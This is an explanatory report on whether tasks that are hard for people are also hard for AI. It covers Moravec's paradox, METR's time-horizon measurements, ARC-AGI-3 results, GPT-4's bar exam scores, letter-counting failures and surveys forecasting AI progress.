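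People still admire human chess players, although any phone can now beat the world champion. They also still follow human tournaments, contrary to what Kasparov expected in 1989. Far fewer people follow the championships for chess programs, which are played at a standard no person can reach, so people must watch human games for something other than the quality of the moves.

Fans seem to admire a person's achievement. The philosopher Denis Dutton gave the example of a listener who is thrilled by the speed of a piano recording and then learns that an engineer sped it up. The notes are the same, but the listener has good reason to feel cheated, because the pianist didn't play that fast. Similarly, a chess player caught taking moves from a phone gets no credit for them, even though they are probably better than any the player would have found alone.

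Preferring human champions or poets is a mistake only if it leads people to underrate the machine. The participants who rated the slogans almost equally but still doubted the software may have made that mistake.

The continued admiration is also evidence against the simplest version of the popular claim, that people stop valuing a skill in humans just because machines have it. Audiences also kept paying to see calculating prodigies after mental arithmetic lost its standing as a sign of intelligence.

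The players themselves may feel differently. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he told the Yonhap News Agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be better than every other player, including machines, although his fans could admire him for being the best human player.

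## Measurements of whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

Projecting human difficulty onto ChatGPT 3.5 misled the people who predicted its answers, because the chatbot failed easy and hard school problems about equally often. Most direct measurements of AI systems, however, show that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines, at least when the tasks are of a similar kind. The popular form of Moravec's paradox implies the opposite, that machines find easy whatever people find hard, in which case projection would be less accurate than guessing.

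### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, he wrote, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". He attributed this to evolution. The parts of the brain that control seeing and moving evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult these skills are. Abstract thought, he argued, only seems difficult because people have not yet mastered it.

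Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more detailed version for the research organisation Epoch AI. He estimates that the brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, about as many as one high-end AI chip. Over the first thirty years of life, roughly a billion seconds, that adds up to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation and learned from far more data than any person sees. They would have been superhuman if they had also learned as efficiently as a brain, so Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

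The human genome is too small to encode these skills directly. It holds less than one gigabyte, and recording the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution can therefore only have shaped the brain's general design and how it learns. Erdil expects the design to be best for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old too, but an animal gains little by being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it.

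Erdil also explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. Strong selection for a skill leaves little variation between people, so nearly everyone is good at it and it looks easy. Mathematics looks hard because some people are ten times as productive as others at mathematical research. He suggests using this variation to forecast that, among tasks people have practised equally, machines should tend to take over sooner where the best people are furthest ahead of the typical person.

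On this basis he predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, and the writing of novels and music before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Mathematics and software have gone roughly as he expected. This supports the theory only modestly, because AI was already improving quickly at both, and anyone extending the trend would have made the same forecast.

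Erdil believes that brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, which would make human and machine difficulty correlate, but that natural selection hides the correlation. If he is right, it should appear among skills that evolution has hardly affected, such as mathematics and programming.

### The tasks nobody mentions

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that the paradox looks true only because people ignore most tasks. Researchers don't write papers about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and serious researchers tend to avoid problems that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves tasks that people can do and machines can't, which make good tests of progress, and tasks that machines do much better than people, which make useful products.

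The table below shows how this could make a paradox appear where none exists. The scores are invented and run from 1 (very easy) to 9 (very hard).

| Task | Human difficulty | Machine difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a bright picture from a dark one | 1 | 2 |
| Play noughts and crosses | 2 | 1 |
| Fold laundry | 1 | 8 |
| Play football | 2 | 9 |
| Multiply 12-digit numbers mentally | 8 | 1 |
| Search a billion web pages for a phrase | 9 | 2 |
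| Predict share prices | 8 | 9 |
| Read an undeciphered script | 9 | 8 |

Across all eight tasks, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is exactly zero. Without the first two and the last two, it is −0.96, which would suggest that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines. Among the four excluded tasks alone, it is +0.96, which would support the opposite conclusion.

Narayanan has shown only how the paradox could be an illusion. Nobody knows how many real tasks belong in each group, and there is no agreed way to count them. He says there are endless tasks that are easy for both people and machines, but there are also endless multiplication problems that are hard for people and easy for machines. The correlation across "all tasks" therefore depends on which tasks are listed, which is a good reason to doubt claims that the paradox is a general law.

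This objection does not refute the evolutionary argument, which is only that old and heavily selected skills are harder than they seem. That can be true without a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty across all tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, but it is not a counterexample because our ancestors did not depend on it for survival. Problems that neither people nor machines can solve are not counterexamples either.

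One of Narayanan's separate objections to the evolutionary argument is that computer vision was a standard example of a skill easy for people and hard for machines, until programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics chips. He is right that nobody could have used the paradox to predict when this would happen, and that it may now be giving people false comfort about robots. But recognising everyday objects took about fifteen years longer than beating Kasparov and needed more powerful hardware, which is roughly what Moravec's argument implies.

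He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. It may depend on common sense, which people learn by seeing and handling things. If so, reasoning isn't easy for machines either. The 1970s programs that Moravec praised could plan how to stack blocks, but programs of that kind failed on less tidy problems. Language models have got much further, but they learned from text written by people who see and handle things, so their success doesn't settle whether reasoning requires that experience.

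### Closed and open domains after the proofs of 2026

Narayanan distinguishes closed domains such as chess, which have complete rules, from open ones such as law and scientific research, rather than comparing human and machine difficulty. In January 2026 he called AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open domains "very much unsolved". He suggested that one obstacle might be the lack of verifiers, because a program can play millions of chess games and get each result immediately, but it can't get quick and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments.

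Later that year AI solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's AI, Claude. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

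Whether this counts against Narayanan depends on what "closed" means. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. But a mathematician looking for a proof has no short list of options, like the 35 or so legal moves in a typical chess position, and may need an idea that nobody has had before. If "closed" means narrow, like chess, the proofs are strong evidence that AI can reason well outside closed domains. They also make it hard to defend Narayanan's claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

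The distinction has held up much better if a closed domain is one where a machine can check the answer. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published results on both tasks that require judgement and tasks a computer can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

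These results also show that human difficulty can be a very poor guide to machine difficulty. Designing a useful test is part of an ordinary job at METR, whereas mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

### Timing people and testing machines

METR's best-known work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), measures human difficulty directly by timing people. Its 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), another is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and a third is to make a financial program run 30 times faster (8 hours).

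Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours altogether. The researchers averaged the times of the successful attempts at each task (using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow ones). They then had each AI model try each task about eight times, with a program marking the results, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate:

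p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as t rises. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so the model has a 50 per cent chance when t equals h. METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, not how long the AI works. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

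OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long, so o3 would have had an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take people about 22 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical, it would have had a 20 per cent chance of completing tasks that take them about nine hours.

In this collection, tasks that took people longer were harder for AI, which is the reverse of the popular paradox. Human time, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the models' average success rate. The fit is this close partly because the longest task takes 108,000 times as long as the shortest. We would expect a model to be better at recognising a shell script than at eight hours of engineering. A wide range raises a correlation, while a narrow one, such as the similar strength of ranked chess players, lowers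 it.

Human time predicts machine success much less well among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If GPT-5's chance of success had been even on every one of these tasks, it would have succeeded on all six runs for only 1 in 64 of them. So some of these tasks are much harder for GPT-5 than others, and human time doesn't show which.

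Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between human time and AI difficulty from the data instead of assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Human time was a good guide overall, but difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

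The result also depends on which people METR times. When Kwa and colleagues used tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted. METR's timings also come only from people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) counted failed human attempts too. This made the tasks the AI models passed look harder, so the models' horizons became 28 to 47 per cent longer, but it hardly changed how fast the horizons were growing.

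Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest horizon at about one working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

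Measuring AI by how long tasks take people makes sense only if human difficulty predicts machine difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) relies on the same connection when it estimates a task's difficulty from how AI models do on it, then uses that estimate to predict how long a person would take. This method would not work for a set of tasks that included both multiplication and folding laundry, because their difficulty for machines doesn't match their difficulty for people.

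METR's tasks are mostly about software, come with clear instructions and can be marked by a computer, so they are far from a random sample of human work. In Kwa and colleagues' tests, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on tidier ones of the same length. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but are very different in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

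### Errors on easy questions

Even where human difficulty predicts an AI's average success, the AI may fail at something very easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues tested three families of language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. For each task they chose a measure of human difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and checked it against how hard people expected the questions to be.

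The models made more errors on questions that were harder for people. But the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to safely stop checking the answers. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. When people were asked to check the answers, they often accepted wrong ones.

So people who trust these models with easy questions after seeing them solve hard ones will be right on average but overconfident. The overconfidence matters most when every answer needs to be correct, though the average may be good enough for comparing two kinds of question.

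In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and other colleagues proposed a way to predict such failures. Their method, ADeLe, replaces a question's single difficulty score with 18 scores for different demands, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of a subject. Each scale starts at 0 for no demand, and most of the questions score between 0 and 5. The researchers used a language model to score about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then worked out a profile for each of 15 language models, showing the level of demand it could meet about half the time on each scale.

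Suppose a model can handle level 4 for knowledge of chemistry but only level 1 for spatial reasoning. It will probably pass a specialist chemistry question that involves no shapes and fail a children's puzzle that requires level 2 spatial reasoning. Someone who judges difficulty on a single scale would find this bizarre. With scores on all 18 scales, the researchers could predict whether well-known models such as GPT-4o would get a new question right with about 88 per cent accuracy.

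Human difficulty is still relevant, because people wrote the descriptions of each level based on what they understand a question to demand. ADeLe mostly shows that adding these demands up into one number loses useful information. It also gives a reason to doubt that a test measures only what its name suggests. For example, it showed that a logical reasoning test taken from civil service exams also required a good deal of specialist knowledge.

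### Puzzles chosen because machines fail them

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to find the exceptions. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first one around puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest version, which consists of simple-looking video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize (2026) announced in March that people scored 100 per cent and leading AI systems 0.26 per cent.

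That 100 per cent means that people can solve every game, not that everybody finds the games easy. The score compares an AI with people who completed the same levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game in which only two of a dozen testers finished every level, so that game is quite hard when measured by the share of people who fail it.

The early scores still looked strange next to AI's other achievements. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was "puzzled" when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, because the model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's verified score in July as 7.78 per cent. So even an AI company expected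 a machine that could do something very hard for people to manage something easier for them.

Part of the explanation was that the standard test setup discarded the model's private reasoning between moves and kept only its notes. The score tripled when OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense it if it grew too long. Zeng and colleagues got 99 per cent on the public games with unmodified models by having them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. The difficulty of a task for a machine therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

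Later models closed most of the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent when the model could keep its reasoning. In the second setup, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few moves even after AI could finish the games, but admitted it was wrong. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in the second, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2 per cent.

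ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so the benchmark can't show how common such tasks are. Its games belong with folding laundry and playing football in the table above. They do prove that such tasks exist, and their history shows that one can stop being hard for machines within nine months. The ARC Prize Foundation is working on a fourth version, meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. If it finds something AI can't do, people may again see this as evidence for Moravec's paradox, even though the test was designed to find such tasks.

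Kwa and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was also built from questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Such a test makes AI look worse compared with people than a random set of questions that people find equally hard would.

### Similar tasks and different ones

Human difficulty can predict machine difficulty well among similar tasks and badly between different kinds. In another invented example, three sums score 6, 7 and 8 for human difficulty and 1, 2 and 3 for machine difficulty. Three physical tasks, walking across a room, climbing stairs and running over rocks, score 1, 2 and 3 for people and 6, 7 and 8 for machines. Within each group, machine difficulty rises by one point for each point of human difficulty, so the correlation is +1, but across all six tasks it is −0.81. METR's results and Moravec's examples can therefore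 both be right.

Most of the measurements fit this explanation. METR's positive correlation comes mainly from software tasks, and Zhou and colleagues found theirs within individual kinds of task, such as addition and anagrams. The starkest mismatches come from comparing different kinds, such as a mathematical conjecture with a video game. Even calculators fit in a sense, because longer multiplications take more work for machines as well as people, though they are still trivial for machines.

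ChatGPT 3.5's results on school mathematics do not fit so well, because the problems were all of one broad kind and human difficulty still predicted almost nothing. The range of difficulty may have been too narrow. Many school problems take a few minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken was a poor predictor of AI performance. But they studied different tasks and measured difficulty by time rather than by the share of people who fail, so this is only a possible explanation.

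It would also be circular to call tasks similar whenever human difficulty predicts a machine's success at them. The grouping needs a separate basis, such as the tasks having the same demand ratings on ADeLe's scales, or all having answers that a computer can check. Grouping tasks by everyday category does not work, because chess and Go are both board games but were very different tasks for machines until AlphaZero learned both. The groups therefore depend on the machine and change when engineers invent a new method.

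A manager who has seen an AI finish several programming jobs that take people a day can reasonably expect it to finish most one-hour programming jobs, though it will still fail at some. The manager has much less reason to expect it to judge which of those jobs were worth doing, even if any experienced employee could.

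## Forecasts and surveys: does the bias distort judgements of progress toward general AI?

People who take a chess win or a famous proof as a sign that general AI is near are generalising far beyond similar tasks, to nearly every task there is. Their argument runs like this:

1. People who have this skill almost always have general intelligence.
2. This machine has the skill.
3. Therefore this machine has general intelligence, or is close to having it.

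The first premise is only about people, so both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion follows only if the skill also accompanies general intelligence in machines, and whether it does depends on how the machine acquired the skill.

### How people and machines come by a skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why the first premise holds for people. Everyone starts out ignorant of chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that could have gone into learning something else. But Deep Blue got its skill from years of work by IBM's engineers, so the general intelligence behind its play was theirs. On this view, people who complain of the AI effect are confusing intelligence with something that intelligent people made.

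A developer with unlimited training data can get a system to any level of skill at a given task, so no single skill proves that a machine is intelligent, except the skill of picking up many new ones. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what was built into it and how much experience it needed. By this measure, two players with the same rating differ greatly if one needed 2,000 games to reach it and the other 20 million.

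A large language model is harder to judge than Deep Blue. One training process gave it all its skills, and nobody built a separate part for law or chemistry, so being good at one thing may well go with being good at others. But the training data may also have covered all of them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model is weak, that it can learn almost anything, or that it has only been trained on material much like the exams. The weak model has a 30 per cent chance of passing any given exam, and the other two have a 90 per cent chance. After three passes, the chance that the model is weak is under 2 per cent, but the other two possibilities are each at 49 per cent. Even a hundred more exams would not separate those two, though a task unlike anything in the training data might.

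The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be tasks of that kind. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, says GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. It also says one early tester called the model OpenAI's worst release ever. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, which most new office workers can manage.

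This combination supports the criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Counting actions within a game also leaves out the model's training data, which Chollet's definition includes as experience. Astra's result is good evidence that it learns new games quickly, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently by his full definition.

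### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four mistakes that she believes make people too optimistic about AI. One is to treat every advance on a narrow task as a step towards general AI, as people did when they called Deep Blue the start of an AI revolution. She repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

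Another mistake is to project human experience onto machines. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked, "Challenging for whom?" Charades is easier than Go for people, but it was far beyond any AI of the time. People also name tests after human abilities, so a program that scores well on a "reading comprehension" test seems to understand what it reads. The last mistake on her list is to assume that intelligence doesn't need a body.

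Treating a narrow advance as a step toward general AI is not always a mistake. Another of Mitchell's examples is the description of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". But GPT-3's successors used the same basic method with more data and computation, and they can do far more, so GPT-3 was a step in a sense that Deep Blue was not. Mitchell also listed holding a conversation among the things that are hardest for machines, and chatbots have since become good at it.

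People can also overrate a machine for a feat that is neither difficult nor prestigious. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The machine had just learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A toddler could do that, so the excitement must have come from something other than the task's difficulty or prestige, perhaps from the novelty of a machine that learned.

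### The bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had scored in about the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take before they can practise. A percentile compares the model with people, so the announcement encouraged readers to imagine it among lawyers. It would be fair to imagine a human candidate that way, since most have spent three years studying law.

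The percentile was also too high. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the figure matched results from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed the previous July. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Another reason for caution is that, in OpenAI's own report, the same model ranked below the 5th percentile in programming contests on the website Codeforces.

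Some of the questions may also have been in the training data. Esposito and Zhang (2026) give a simple formula for this problem in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. The power of a question to distinguish between models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models have already met the question or optimised for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every model passes or every model fails cannot rank them. If z is 1, the question is worthless for this purpose, however hard it is. The programmer Horace He found a case that looked much like this in 2023. GPT-4 solved all ten of the easy Codeforces problems he tried from before 2021, and none of ten recent ones.

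People who concluded that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job overrated it. As Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor pointed out at the time, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. But the exams were a fairly good guide to the direction of progress. GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam, and GPT-4 also beat it on most of the other exams in OpenAI's report, so anyone who concluded that language models were improving quickly in many subjects was right.

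### Strawberries and blueberries

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a machine because it fails at something easy. In 2024, when people asked ChatGPT how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", it often said twice. In August 2025 the newer GPT-5 told users that "blueberry" has three b's. These failures looked damning because a six-year-old can count letters, much as the ability model of Dreyfuss and Raux would predict.

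Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into chunks, often whole words or large parts of words, and gives each chunk a number. The model receives these numbers instead of the letters in "strawberry", so it has to learn the spelling some other way. Later models can usually avoid miscounting the letters by writing the word out one letter at a time before counting.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the general mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when something else about the task may have caused it. One of their examples compares people and language models on sentences with several nested clauses. People seemed better at making the verbs agree with their subjects, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had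 received none of these. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave a model a few examples first, it did as well as people or better.

Counting causes trouble in tests of other abilities too. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. The models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles also require counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

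More computation is sometimes enough to correct a model's answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small experimental model that was tested on identifying what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars. Its preferred answer was "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more rounds.

Such explanations can turn into excuses, since anyone determined to defend a model can find something to blame for any failure. To guard against this, Millière and Rathkopf reasonably count a demand as separate from the ability only if experiments show that the cause of the failure lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. Whatever the cause, a user who needs letters counted still gets the wrong answer.

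They also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", the habit of dismissing a machine's success because the machine works differently from a person. A model that had learned a general method for addition could really add, even if no school teaches that method, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums would fail on any sum outside the table. This is a more precise version of Hofstadter's point about aeroplanes.

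### ChatGPT against a 1979 cartridge

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600. By his account, ChatGPT lost badly at the beginner level. It confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. It attributed these mistakes to the Atari's abstract icons, but played no better after he switched to standard chess notation.

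Trouble seeing the board therefore didn't fully explain the loss. The model does seem to have been poor at keeping track of the position through a long game, though the evidence is one man's informal test. The story spread because it was funny for an advanced chatbot to lose to a toy from the 1970s, but we can learn little about AI in general from the result. Poor chess is weak evidence of poor reasoning even in people, and *Video Chess* can only play chess, using the search that Shannon described, whereas ChatGPT can do many other tasks.

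Fifteen months later, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone who had concluded from the Atari game or the strawberry miscounts that language models had no future in hard reasoning was badly wrong. People who only laughed at these failures, or decided not to trust ChatGPT to play chess, were not mistaken.

In 2019 the writer Scott Alexander used the mistakes of GPT-2, a language model of the time, to predict what larger models could do, in a passage quoted by the mathematician Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* GPT-2 couldn't count past five without mistakes, and Alexander predicted that it would fail at adding four-digit numbers. But it had learned to count to five without being taught, so he expected a similar program with a thousand times more data and computation to learn addition. He then applied the same reasoning to P versus NP, one of the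 great open problems in mathematics. He learned more from an easy failure than the people who laughed at "strawberry" did, because he asked what would happen to the errors as models grew, while they mostly looked at one error in one model.

### What AI researchers predicted

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For the first, in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 of the 1,634 replied. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies.

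The headline forecasts depend so heavily on wording that a modest bias would be hard to detect in them. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The date for tasks also became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

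The forecasts for particular tasks are more useful, because some of the dates have passed.

| Task | Survey | Even odds by about | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score in 2025 |
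| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Done in 2026, with AI |

Most of these errors are what we would expect if researchers judged how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people. They expected machines to fold laundry soon and to solve contest mathematics a generation later, but the mathematics came first. In 2023 they expected a robot electrician ten years before an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Many of these specialists must have heard of Moravec's paradox, so knowing about the bias does not seem to have been enough to remove it.

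The researchers may instead have simply underestimated language models and overestimated robots, without considering how hard the tasks are for people. Essays are easy compared with the Putnam, yet the researchers also expected AI to take longer to write them than it did. The five tasks in the table were chosen for this report because they have clear outcomes, and five is too few to settle the question. The survey question about open problems also didn't specify how much human help was allowed, and Alpöge gave Claude a good deal. A fair test would have a separate group of people rate the human difficulty and prestige of every task on the AI Impacts list, then check whether the forecast dates were later than the actual dates for the tasks they rated highly and earlier for the rest.

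Mitchell cites the median forecasts of surveys from 2016 and 2018 as signs of optimism. They gave even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060. By late 2026 it was more natural to ask whether the surveyed researchers had been too cautious. General AI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows who was right about the date.

### Experts, company staff and the public

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. Doubts about robots cannot explain these late dates, because the question excludes mainly physical occupations. But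 the panel answered before most of the year's mathematical results, and a single date doesn't show which occupations people thought would take AI longest to master, or why.

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public.

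If the public were badly misjudging today's machines by projecting human difficulty onto them, the groups should also have disagreed about what machines can do now. Their agreement suggests that their forecasts differ because they have different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Projection could still matter, because people may assume that an achievement as rare and prestigious among humans as a Nobel Prize is far off for machines. But the staff also see unreleased models, have a financial interest in success and chose to work at an AI company. The survey can't separate these influences, and it doesn't show that the staff are right.

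*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a related survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, conducted in May 2024. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience, meaning that it sees and feels things from its own point of view, to match people as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities listed. If a machine writes a good novel, members of the public who hold this view will have to either accept that it has feelings or deny that it really wrote a novel. This is Shannon's dilemma, with experience in place of thinking. Yet the two groups made similar forecasts, both giving even odds that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050.

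No survey so far isolates the bias from other causes of error. The surveys all ask when or whether something will happen, and a wrong answer can come from bad wording, self-interest, a misjudged trend or ignorance as easily as from projection. Dreyfuss and Raux could separate these causes in their experiments on ChatGPT's school mathematics because they had the answers and measured the difficulty of every problem. Forecasters of general AI have no answers to check against and no such measure of difficulty.

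### The Riemann hypothesis

The proofs of 2026 are a current example of the same problem, and a more extreme one than chess. The Riemann hypothesis was the most prestigious open problem in mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compares its proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone.

Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. According to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. In 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic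 of the AI industry, had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by presenting the problem as a goal for AI. These forecasts were too late, which is consistent with projection, but mathematicians also had an ordinary reason for caution, since the problem had survived every previous attempt.

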